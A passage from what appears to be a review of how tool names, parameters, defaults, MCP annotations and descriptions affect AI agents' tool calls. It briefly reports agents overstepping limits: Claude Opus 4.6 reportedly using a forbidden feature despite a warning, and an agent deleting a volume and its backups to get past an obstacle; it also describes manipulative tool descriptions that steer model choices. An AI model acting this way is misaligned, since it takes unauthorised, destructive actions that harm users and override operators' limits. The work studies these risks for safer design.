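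In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same test on three very small models. They renamed 15 tools to `tool_00` through `tool_14` but kept the descriptions and parameter lists. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still always chose the right tool, while Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%.

Meaningless parameter names did more harm in their tests. Here, Wu and colleagues chose the tool in advance, often one that didn't suit the request, and gave the tools no descriptions. When they replaced the parameter names with labels such as `p1` and `p2`, the share of calls that used the right parameter names fell from 70% to 10% for Gemma, from 27% to zero for Qwen and from 53% to 30% for Llama. The task was artificial, and the models are far behind current ones. A validator would at least catch this kind of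 error, since the calls don't fit the schema.

Together, these tests suggest that names and descriptions can partly substitute for each other. An agent can manage with an opaque tool name if the description is specific, and probably with a thin description if the name is clear. If a tool relies on only one of them, the agent has no backup when that one is vague or wrong.

### Tools that resemble each other

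A clear name may not be enough if two tools do nearly the same thing. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the models. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it, recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model named a tool, and averaged them into what they call a *tool vector*. A new request probably needs the tool whose vector is most similar to the request's activations.

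The researchers could also change a model's choice by adding the difference between two tool vectors to its activations. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool for 56% to 78% of pairs. But it never worked for the pair `send_email` and `send_message`, whose vectors were almost parallel. In separate tasks with ten similar tools each, it switched about two-thirds of calls overall, and fewer when the two tools were more alike.

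These failures occurred when researchers tried to steer the model, so they don't prove that a model left alone confuses `send_email` with `send_message`. Requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard provide better evidence about mistakes. The model was more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tool vectors. When used to rank calls by risk, the gap between the two similarities scored 0.61 to 0.78 on four models, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are rough because each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

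A designer can't read a hosted model's activations, but may not need to. Given only the request, a simple program that compares the meaning of sentences identified the right tool about as well as the activations did. On the sets of similar tools, it did better than the activations of two of the three models. A developer could collect typical requests for each tool and check which ones are also close in meaning to another tool. This would be an easy way to find tools to consider merging or renaming, although Wu and colleagues did not test whether doing so prevents errors.

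### Names that contradict what the software does

So far, the names have been vague or hard to tell apart. A name can also be clear and wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describe a case in which Gemma-3-27B had to explain a 50-line animation script containing this function:

```js
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
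}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but the model claimed the range was 2 to 9. `Math.random()` gives a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. Multiplying it by 10 and rounding down gives 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. The parameter names suggest a range from `min` to `max`, which is probably what the programmer wanted, but the code can return a number above `max`.

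With the original names, the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 of 30. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

The edit changed only the names, and the difference is far too large to be chance, so we can conclude that the names affected the model's responses to this prompt. The result is much weaker evidence about names in general, because all 30 responses come from one prompt and one model, which had to answer without reasoning first. The example was also selected. An automated system searched many conversations for unexpected behaviour, another model proposed and ran the edits, and Karvonen and colleagues then picked this example to illustrate their method.

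A broader study found smaller effects. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to predict the output of 133 fairly complex programs, then gave the programs misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. Accuracy fell for every model on both sets of programs, by only 0.3 to 9 points. Names made of nearly indistinguishable characters usually lowered accuracy more, by up to 24 points. So the `max` and `min` case looks like an extreme example of a common but mostly modest weakness.

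Both studies asked models to interpret code, not to call tools. The danger for agents is probably greater than the comparison suggests. Gemma could have traced the arithmetic in the code, but an agent that calls a tool named `random_number` with parameters `max` and `min` can't see the arithmetic. It will assume the names are accurate unless the description corrects them or an odd result reveals the problem.

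### Parameters that can't express the request

Hasan and colleagues describe a finance assistant that fetched several years of share prices to answer a question about one month. Its tool had a `period` parameter that took values such as "1mo", "1y" and "10y", which presumably count back from today. Without properly defined start and end dates, the assistant could cover last March only by choosing a period long enough to include it.

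In the account, the team switched to a version with `start_date` and `end_date`, each in the form yyyy-mm-dd, and the agent then requested only the dates it needed. This is an illustrative story, not a measured experiment, and the new version both named the dates clearly and dropped `period` from the description. We can't tell whether the agent would have used the dates correctly if the description had still offered `period`, the easier option.

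Still, this problem doesn't depend on how a model reads names. If an interface doesn't allow a narrow request, even a careful caller has to make a broad one. With share prices, this wastes time and money. A tool that deletes log files and accepts only "last month" or "everything" would have the same defect, with worse results.

### Do alarming names deter agents?

Some programmers put warnings in names. In React, a widely used library for building web pages, the property that inserts raw HTML into a page is called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` because it can let an attacker's script run. The cryptography.io library similarly names one of its layers "hazmat". Such warnings should suit agents because an agent sees the name whenever it chooses a call, whereas it may not see a warning on a documentation page. Promotional wording can attract calls, so alarming wording might discourage them.

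One reported incident suggests that a warning in a name doesn't always stop an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the model was more prone to overly agentic behaviour when using a computer, meaning that it took steps the user had not authorised. Claudius Papirus describes one example in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the card. The model used a feature of an internal tool even though the name of the environment variable (a setting that programs read when they run) included the words "Do not use it for something else or you will be fired".

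This is a second-hand account of one incident, so we can't tell from it how often the model heeds such names. The warning was also badly suited to an agent. "Something else" means little to an agent that doesn't know the permitted purpose, and the threat of dismissal is aimed at employees. The name apparently didn't indicate what harm the feature could do or what to use instead.

Experiments on ordinary names give some reason to expect a deterrent effect when the agent has an alternative. The name `recipient_id` was enough to shift almost all calls to a rival tool. In the canary-tool experiment, the hosted models rarely called an outdated tool whose definition included an old date or version number. In both cases, the clue was a fact about the tool, and the agent had a suitable alternative.

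An agent is most likely to ignore a warning when the dangerous tool seems to be the only way to finish the task. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly used a forbidden feature to get its work done, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a volume to get past an obstacle. To test how a tool's name affects this behavior, researchers could give the same tool a plain name or an alarming one, then set some tasks that need the tool and others that only tempt the agent to use it. They would have to count both wrongful calls and refusals to make a correct call, because otherwise a name that stopped agents from deleting anything would look like a success.

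Until someone has run such a test, a name that states the consequence is probably better than one that only sounds dangerous. An agent that reads `delete_volume_and_backups` can check whether the user asked to delete the backups too. The name `dangerously_delete_volume` signals a need for caution but doesn't show that the backups will also be deleted.

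## Do safe defaults protect agents as they protect programmers?

A safe default protects programmers only when they leave the parameter out. How much it protects an agent depends on how often the agent omits the parameter and what value it supplies otherwise.

### Why callers keep or replace a default

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) lists three reasons from earlier research why people keep defaults: they may take the default as a recommendation, keeping it saves effort, and they pay less attention to the alternatives. None of these requires a person to know which value is safe, so a safe default can protect a novice.

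A model saves almost no effort by leaving a field out. When a request doesn't mention an optional parameter, the model may do one of three things:

- *Leave it out.* The tool applies its default, and a safe default prevents harm.
- *Write a value out of habit.* GPT-4 did this when it asked for Java's weak encryption mode by name. The default then has no effect.
- *Invent a value because the field is there.* The default again has no effect, unless the model has seen it and copies it.

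That exception matters because a default can appear in two places. The tool's code applies it when the call omits a value, and developers can also list it in the parameter schema, where the model reads it before writing the call.

Montero-Porras and colleagues tested whether showing models a default makes them more likely to choose it. Seven models played two games in groups of four, choosing a number from 0 to 30. In one game they took tokens from a shared resource, and in the other they contributed tokens to a project that paid out only if the group gave at least 60. The researchers compared the probability a model assigned to a number with and without a line that pre-filled that number. The table shows the average increase, where 0.5 means a rise of 50 percentage points, such as from 10% to 60%.

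| How the line presented the number | Taking | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the model can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, with an invitation to pick any number | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by "the system" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Small changes in wording could have a large effect. In the taking game, Llama 3.3 gave a pre-filled 18 a probability of 0.99 with the first wording and almost 0 with the third. The third wording weakened cooperative defaults in that game as much as harmful ones, so a designer can't count on models to follow only the good defaults.

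These models played games rather than calling tools, and they had to answer without explaining themselves. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) also tested eight older models with one option labelled as the default. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cherep, Maes and Singh which found that agents can respond to such nudges much more strongly than people. If that carries over to tool definitions, a designer should state a safe default in the schema as well as in the code. Stating an unsafe default could make it worse.

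### Developers with an AI assistant

The clearest recent evidence for safe defaults still comes from programmers. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks each. One was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through Google OAuth, which gives a program limited access to an account without the user's password. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant then running GPT-4o, and the other without AI. The researchers told everyone they would assess the code for security as well as correctness.

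Copilot helped developers get their code working. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 succeeded without it. But none of the programs the researchers checked for security was fully secure, with or without Copilot. The table shows the misuses in the connection task.

| Misuse | Without Copilot | With Copilot | If the developer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 | Java checks the certificate |
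| Not checking the host name | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 | Java skips the check |
| Old or unspecified TLS version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 | The result depends on the Java version |

Java's default *trust manager*, the component that decides which certificates to accept, protected 41 of the 44 developers. Nobody added the host name check, which Java left to developers. Similarly, none of the OAuth programs included PKCE, which developers also had to add themselves. PKCE confirms that the program finishing a login is the one that started it.

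The same people wrote both certificate checks with the same API, which makes the contrast between them striking. But the comparison isn't a controlled test of defaults, because the checks also differ in how well known they are and how hard they are to add. The researchers had also put their server's certificate on each machine's trusted list, so the safe default worked immediately. In ordinary work, a test server's certificate often fails the check, which gives developers a reason to turn it off.

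Copilot also sometimes overrode the safe default. When one participant asked it to act as a security expert, it still wrote a trust manager that accepted every certificate, with a note to replace it before real use. It went back to the default when the participant asked it to double-check.

### What agents do with optional and required fields

No published experiment seems to have changed a tool parameter's default and measured the harm agents then did, so the claim that safe defaults prevent agents' mistakes is largely untested. The closest evidence is about how agents handle fields the user didn't mention.

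Sometimes an agent should leave a field at its default value. In a case from *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of models that check tool calls, a user asks for all of someone's internships. The tool has a field for the name of a particular experience, which should stay at its default, "Not specified".

Agents often fill in settings instead of leaving them blank. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine models that can run on a single graphics card, giving them 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. Depending on the model and whether it could reason first, 5.5% to 19.7% of calls contained at least one invented value. Most of these values were for settings the user had never mentioned, such as file paths and options. Some of those settings presumably had defaults, which the invented values overrode. The count excludes true-or-false parameters such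 as `force`, so it doesn't measure how often agents turn on a dangerous option. It also excludes any value that appears in the schema, so copying a documented default didn't count as inventing.

Tzanis and Klontzas also wrote 174 requests that lacked a required value. Agents invented the value in up to 62.1% of cases, and even the model with the best overall accuracy did so in 27.6%. The researchers counted a response as correct only if the agent made the call with the field left empty, which agents did in at most 5.7% of cases. This standard is harsh, since an agent that asked the user for the value failed.

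Stronger models may guess less. In the canary-tool experiment, hosted models rarely called a tool that required a key they didn't have, but they also had another tool that worked. A model with only one tool may be more likely to make something up.

Two other studies changed the set of parameters but didn't measure harm. Li and colleagues added an optional `cc` field to one of two email tools. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, models chose that tool in 45% to 63% of trials, so the extra field made little difference to which tool they called. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model revise 123 MCP servers over several rounds, with changes such as adding optional price limits to a train search. Most kinds of change lowered the agents' scores, but removing parameters left them almost unchanged (+0.08 on a ten-point scale). The revisions were meant to preserve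 what each tool did, so this result applies to parameters that the tasks didn't need. A designer might well be able to remove a risky option that few tasks need instead of choosing a default for it.

Marking fields as either required or optional can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues describe a cloud-network tool in which `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Production APIs usually explain such rules in prose, so a call can omit a field the task needs and still pass the schema check. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision lets a tool's input schema use any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard, including those for writing conditional rules that software can check.

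Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal a dangerous default. Under the scoring instructions in *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, an agent that is missing a value can either ask for it or use a reasonable default. The agent could therefore get credit for using a default whose effects nobody has tested.

### Choosing between a default and a required field

A designer can compare the options by estimating the expected loss per call. Let q be the probability that the agent leaves the field out, L(d) the average loss when the tool then applies default d, and S the loss per call from values the agent sets itself:

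```
E(d) = q·L(d) + S
```

Take a tool that deletes old records and has an `environment` field, which can be "test" or "production". The following numbers are invented:

- Wrongly deleting live records costs 1,000, wrongly deleting test records costs 5, and asking the user costs 1.
- The agent leaves the field out in 40% of calls. In nine out of ten of these, the user meant the test system.
- In the other 60%, the agent sets the field, and one time in a hundred it wrongly writes "production". So S = 0.6 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 6.

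L is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 if the field defaults to production and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it defaults to test.

Making the field required brings q down to zero, because software rejects any call without it. But the agent still doesn't know the answer in the 40% of cases where it would have left the field out. Suppose it guesses in a share g of them, at an average loss of G per guess, and asks the user in the rest, at a cost of c. If one guess in ten is a wrong "production", G is 100. The expected loss is then:

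```
E(required) = 0.4·(g·G + (1 − g)·c) + S
```

| Design | Loss when the agent has no value | Loss from values it sets anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults to production | 360 | 6 | 366 |
| Defaults to test | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Required, and the agent always asks | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Required, and the agent guesses half the time | 20.2 | 6 | 26.2 |

Requiring the agent to fill in the field is far better than defaulting to production, but worse than defaulting to test if the agent guesses. With the test default, almost all the remaining loss comes from values the agent sets itself, which no default can prevent.

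A required field is better than a default d only when g·G + (1 − g)·c is less than L(d). This can happen when no value is harmless. Suppose the tool installs urgent security updates, and updating only the test system leaves the live one exposed, causing a loss of 200. L(test) is now 0.1 × 200 = 20. With the other numbers unchanged, the designer should require the field only if the agent guesses in fewer than about 19% of the cases where it lacks a value. The most accurate conventional agent that Tzanis and Klontzas tested guessed more often than that, in 27.6% of such cases. A field such as an email's recipient has no sensible default, so the designer has to require it and reduce guessing in some other way.

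When a field is required, the tool's code also can't distinguish a value the agent guessed from one the user specified. If the field is optional and the agent leaves it out, the code can detect that nobody chose a value.

The designer can keep that information by leaving the field optional, giving it no default, and having the server request the value when it is missing. In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server can do this by returning a result marked `input_required` that lists the missing input. The client then sends the call again with the answers. This helps only if the client gets the answers from the user rather than letting the model guess.

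Tzanis and Klontzas built a stricter version of the same idea. Their model picks values from options that ordinary code has extracted from the request and the schema, and never writes values itself. It changes an optional setting only when it gives the new value a probability of at least 0.7. If a required value is missing, the agent shows the user a fixed question. With six models, this design correctly identified the missing value in 86% to 94% of the 174 incomplete requests, and it never invented a value. In two to six cases per model, it filled the gap with another value from the request. The tests involved no real users, so they don't show how people would respond to the questions.

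A safe default helps only when its field controls where the call goes. At PocketOS, the volume's identifier alone determined what the agent deleted, so an `environment` field that defaulted to "test" would have helped only if the API had checked that the volume belonged to that environment.

### What MCP assumes when a server is silent

MCP also has safe defaults, but they apply when a tool's author leaves something out, not when the agent does. An author can attach *annotations* that describe to the client how risky a tool is. A blog post on these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four that describe behaviour, along with the value a client should assume if the author omits one. The list of changes in the July 2026 revision doesn't mention any of them.

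| Annotation | What it tells the client | Assumed if absent | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | If true, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | If true, show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | If true, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | True | If true, treat its output with suspicion |

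A client should therefore assume that a tool with no annotations may delete things, do further damage if called twice, and bring in untrusted content. The loss rule supports this assumption because wrongly treating a tool as dangerous leads to an unnecessary confirmation, while wrongly treating it as safe could lose a database.

MCP's tool annotations are only hints because the protocol can't guarantee that they're accurate. A server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The compromise was that clients should distrust annotations from servers they don't trust, and that each client can decide how much weight to give annotations. For guarantees, the blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a tool where it can reach very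 little).

The cautious defaults also depend on clients applying them, which some do more strictly than others. Other software can reverse the defaults before they reach the client. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, part of a framework for offering scientific tools to models, sets `readOnlyHint` to true and `destructiveHint` to false unless someone changes them. A comment in the code gives database queries as the reason, and the settings are reasonable for those. But if someone adds a tool that deletes data and forgets the annotations, the framework labels it read-only and non-destructive.

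Caution also has drawbacks, because an annotation describes a whole tool, not a single call. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* documents an `execute_sql` tool that can create a dataset, delete rows or drop a table, depending on the query. An accurate annotation has to cover the worst of these, so a client that relies on it will show the same warning for creating a dataset as for dropping a table. People may then stop reading the warnings. According to the blog post, developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead.

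### Agents that override safe defaults

A capable agent may override a safe default that blocks its task. For example, if a deletion fails because `force` is off, the agent can turn it on. The PocketOS deletion and Claude Opus 4.6's reported use of a forbidden feature make this a reasonable worry, although neither involved overriding a default. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents override defaults.

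The loss rule gives a rough estimate of this effect. As agents fill in more fields themselves, q falls, and so does the benefit of a safe default. Suppose the agent in the deletion example omits `environment` in only 5% of calls and makes mistakes at the same rate when it sets the field. The expected loss is 54.5 with a production default and about 9.5 with a test default. The safe default still prevents most of the loss because a single wrong deletion does so much damage. If the agent also wrote "production" more often when the test default got in its way, S would rise and could cancel the benefit.

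A safe default makes an agent's risky choices visible to other people and programs. If the default environment isn't production, the agent has to write `environment="production"` in the call to delete live records. The application can log that value, compare it with the user's request or hold the call for approval. If production is the default, a call that deletes live data may not mention production.

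Some overrides are correct, since users sometimes want to delete live records. If the agent should never delete them, the designer should remove the option from the agent's version of the tool and give the agent credentials that work only on the test system, instead of relying on a default.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving agents the same tool with a safe default, an unsafe default or a required field. Some tasks should be possible with the safe default, some should need an override that the user has authorised, and some should tempt the agent to override the default unnecessarily. The researchers would need to record whether the agent omitted the field, copied the default or wrote something else, as well as what the call did. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the default had protected the agent or had never been used.

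## Where should instructions, warnings and error messages appear?

Unlike a default, a warning works only if it is in the agent's context when the agent writes a call, so its placement matters. Suppose deleting a storage volume also deletes its backups. A designer could put a warning about this in several places.

| Place | When the agent reads it | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Before each choice of tool | The tool's author |
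| Field description | At the same time, next to the field | The tool's author |
| System prompt | From the start of the session | The application's developer |
| Project or skill file | At the start, or when the agent loads the file | The user's team or a third party |
| Separate documentation | Only if the agent opens it or the application supplies it | The owner of the service |
| Error message | After a call fails | The tool's author |

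Someone who publishes a tool over MCP usually controls only the tool definition and what the tool returns. Railway put its warning about permanent deletions in its API documentation, which the agent at PocketOS apparently never opened.

A warning about deletion in a tool's definition takes up context even in sessions where the agent deletes nothing, so some applications let the model search for tools instead of loading every definition. The agent then sees a tool's description, and any warning in it, only after a search finds the tool.

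### What tool descriptions leave out

Hasan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components, and an average below 3 counted as a smell.

| Component | What it should tell the agent | Tools with the smell |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Where the tool fails or works badly | 89.8% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use the tool | 89.3% |
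| Parameters | What each input means, beyond its type | 84.3% |
| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences of detail | 79.1% |
| Examples | What correct use looks like | 77.9% |
| Purpose | What the tool does | 56.0% |

In all, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. Servers run by established organisations were not measurably better than those run by volunteers. PayPal's `create_invoice` tool, for instance, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." An agent can't tell from this whether the call also sends the invoice to the customer.

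Dropping the requirement that every tool have examples, which may seem too strict, would barely change the result, because only one more tool would meet the standard.

A description can also be complete but wrong. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare tool descriptions with the code behind them across 10,831 MCP servers. The most common of its 18 smells, a tool name that other tools also used, affected 73% of the servers. Descriptions gave a parameter the wrong meaning in 3,449 cases, didn't declare something the tool did in 931, and left out side effects in 773.

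Undeclared behaviour and undocumented side effects are among the rarer smells, but they probably matter most for safety, because an agent can learn only from the tool's description that a call does more than the user asked for. The counts are approximate because they come from one older model's reading of the code.

### Do fuller descriptions help?

Hasan and colleagues tested whether repairing the smells helps agents by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the tool descriptions in a benchmark of 231 tasks, such as analysing share prices and planning routes. They gave the model results from real tool calls, including some designed to fail, to help it write examples and limitations. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and the average number of steps per task with the old and new descriptions.

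| Model | Completed, old | Completed, new | Steps, old | Steps, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The share of tasks completed rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%. Success rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task type and fell in four. The largest fall was 9 points, for GLM-4.5 on web searches.

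The rise in steps is less certain than it looks. For three of the models, the old figures come from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and the new runs also used a different web search server. The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next with both sets of descriptions, and it took fewer steps with the new ones. However, it got a shorter version of the new descriptions, without examples or parameter explanations, because its context was too small for the full text. Length may therefore explain part of the difference, but so may changes unrelated to the descriptions.

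More steps aren't necessarily bad. In one route-planning task, the agent went from 9 steps to 19 and met 10 of the 11 requirements instead of 8. But every extra call that changes something is another chance to change the wrong thing, and the study didn't distinguish these calls from ones that only look things up.

Some parts of a description helped more than others. On the finance tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 67.5% with only the purpose and guidelines, and 57.5% with the full description. The guidelines for the share-price tool included an instruction to set the end date one day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. A model couldn't have guessed that from the schema. The limitations for the same tool included a vague remark about a contradiction that needed "disambiguation", which GPT-4.1-mini had apparently written without resolving the contradiction.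 No single combination of parts was best for every set of tasks, and the full description worked best for route planning.

These results suggest that a designer should begin with facts about the tool that would surprise a competent reader. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* similarly advises describing a tool as you would to a new colleague and spelling out whatever you would normally take for granted, such as special query formats. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, it noticed that the model kept adding "2025" to its queries, and it corrected this with a better tool description. The company mentions "dramatic improvements" from small refinements but mostly gives no figures for individual changes, so the article is useful as a report of its experience with its own tools but does not test the advice.

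Anthropic recommends naming a parameter `user_id` instead of `user`, which makes sense if the agent has an identifier. If the agent has only an email address, such a name can deter it, as Li and colleagues found with `recipient_id`.

### Examples in tool descriptions and in code

Removing the examples from the full descriptions made no statistically significant difference to how many tasks agents completed. But code examples greatly reduced misuse in the generated security code that Lu and colleagues tested. Both results can be true because the examples served different purposes.

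A tool's schema already shows most of what a correct call looks like. If a tool takes a ticker symbol and two dates, an example call adds little. A programmer writing code to encrypt a file has no schema that shows how to combine the calls. They have to choose several calls, put them in the right order and pass values from one to the next, and a complete example shows a safe way to do this.

The comparisons also had different baselines. Lu and colleagues added examples to a prompt that contained only the task, while Hasan and colleagues removed them from descriptions that still had guidelines, limitations and parameter explanations. If the remaining text gave the same information, removing the examples would do little harm even if they were useful on their own. With GPT-4.1 on the finance tasks, a description with only the purpose and examples did slightly better (62.5%) than the full one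 (57.5%).

The measures differed too. Hasan and colleagues counted completed tasks, and an example might prevent a harmful call without changing that count. Their test was also small, with 192 tasks across five combinations of a model and a type of task. Without examples, success fell slightly in three combinations, rose in one and stayed the same in one. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a modest one.

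If a tool has a few plain fields, its designer can probably use the space for something more helpful than an example. An example is more likely to be worth including when the schema leaves the form of a value open, as with a query language, or when the agent must make several calls in a fixed order to get a safe result.

### Descriptions that attract calls

Wang and colleagues measured how much descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. They generated different descriptions for ten servers without changing the code, then sent GPT-4o-mini 1,000 requests. The table shows how often the model chose a server whose description was good or poor in one respect.

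| Quality | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality (what the tool does and when to use it) | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy (agreement with the code) | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness (parameters, results and side effects) | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

The model couldn't check the descriptions against the code, so the effect of accuracy probably came from something that accompanied it, such as more precise wording. If so, a precise but false description might attract just as many calls.

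Wang and colleagues also took groups of five real servers that did the same job and improved the description of one server in each group. GPT-4o-mini chose the improved server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers don't compare the 72% with how often the model chose the same server before the change, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Praise in a tool's description can make models choose it over an identical tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one description, calling that tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and telling the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used that tool correctly 7.48 times as often as the other one, and Qwen2.5-7B 7.84 times as often. These figures cover both orders of the tools, because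 without any edit GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often. Adding a usage example had a much smaller effect, increasing use by a factor of 1.13 for GPT-4.1 and 1.6 for Qwen.

These models are old, but boastful wording still led newer ones to call a tool in the canary-tool experiment. The choice between two identical tools is harmless, but recommending a tool "whenever possible" is riskier when it deletes things and a safer one is available. Some attacks also work by misleading an agent through the text that is meant to guide it.

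If one sentence can multiply a tool's use by seven, a warning such as "Do not use this to free up space; use `archive_volume`" could plausibly reduce it. Faghih and colleagues tested only edits meant to attract calls, so this is a guess.

### What agents read without being told

Documentation outside the tool definition helps only if the agent opens it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced LibraryDesignBench. In this benchmark, one agent designs a code library, and three less capable agents then write programs with it. The researchers also gave agents established libraries written by people and logged every command the agents used to look inside them.

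In one test, a short prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code. In 24% of these runs, the model never opened the library, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version. The libraries it skipped were all well known. It skipped Beautiful Soup, which reads web pages, in 85% of runs. In most of the resulting programs, the model still used the library, working from memory.

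Relying on memory is sensible when the model's memory is accurate, and a programmer who had used a library for years might do the same. But in the libraries that most people use, the model would then not read any warning added after its training.

When agents did search, they mostly looked for names they already expected to find. Across the tests, 64% to 87% of their search terms looked like the names of functions or types, while only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. Agents searching this way can easily miss a warning under a heading such as "Security considerations". They are more likely to see a comment directly above the function's definition, because the search that finds the function will often show the lines around it.

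Agents can also miss information when they search for it. In one run at a low reasoning setting, the agent looked for "Stemmer" in a text-search library to find out whether the library could match different forms of a word. It kept only the first 100 lines of output, which cut off the relevant part, and decided that the feature didn't exist. Its program scored zero, while six attempts at higher settings used the feature and scored 79 to 96 out of 100.

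An application can get an agent to read the manual, but that alone doesn't make the result correct. A longer prompt told Luna to read the documentation first, then the examples, and then to search for each concept in the task. Luna read documentation or examples before writing any code in 100% of runs, up from 13% with the short prompt. It missed 5% of the functions used in the expert solution, down from 36%. Its programs became simpler but passed no more tests (84.5%, compared with 85.9% with the short prompt).

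### Facts that were missing when the agent needed them

Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 programs that passed only some of their tests and were longer than an expert's version. In 64% of them, the code was longer mainly because the library was too rigid or took too much code to use. For example, a function might not let the caller change its sort order. Missing features were the main reason in only 14%.

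The most common reason for failed tests, in 188 of the 810 programs, was that the agent had found the right function but not a fact needed to use it correctly, such as a default, a required setting or a condition that had to hold first. The same kind of gap leads people to misuse `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`. A single GPT-5.6 Luna agent made all these judgements and nobody checked them by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.

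Orlanski and colleagues then asked whether designers could do better if they knew that only agents would use the library. They told GPT-6 Astra to write sample programs before designing anything, to ship those programs as runnable examples, and to have other agents try the library. The average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4 out of 100, almost matching the 46.6 for libraries written by people. The programs became shorter but not more correct, and designing each library cost nearly twice as much.

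The benchmark didn't measure security. A call that hides every choice makes a program short whether or not those choices are safe, so Java's one-line request for AES would look like good design by this measure.

### Files of instructions

Developers increasingly keep instructions for agents in separate files. One common form is the *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts for one kind of task. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's version loads only a name and a short summary when a session starts. The agent reads the rest once it decides it needs the skill. It therefore sees a warning in the body only after choosing the skill, but ideally before acting.

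The usual advice on writing skills may push warnings even further away. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) gathered best practices from 29 sources and found that over 99% of 238 popular skill files broke at least one. One practice is to keep the main file general and move specific guidance into separate reference documents. This saves context, but the agent sees that guidance only if it decides to open the document. A fact such as "deleting a volume deletes its backups" should stay in the main file even though it is specific.

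Loading a file also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Voria et al. (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied context files, which hold a project's standing instructions for coding agents. They turned explicit instructions into scripts that checked the agents' changes to the code. Overall, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never, depending on the type of instruction and on the agent.

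### The same instruction in different places

No published experiment seems to have tested the same warning in a tool description, a system prompt and an error message and compared how many mistakes agents made. Three studies are close enough to this design to be useful.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested whether making a system prompt longer is enough to improve results. Qwen3-4B, a small model, scored 22.9 on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with the standard prompt and 23.6 when the prompt appeared twice. It scored 36.0 with two relevant instructions added and 37.5 with the full set. Each score comes from a single run and could vary by about 3 points, which is more than the gain from repeating the prompt but far less than the gain from adding instructions.

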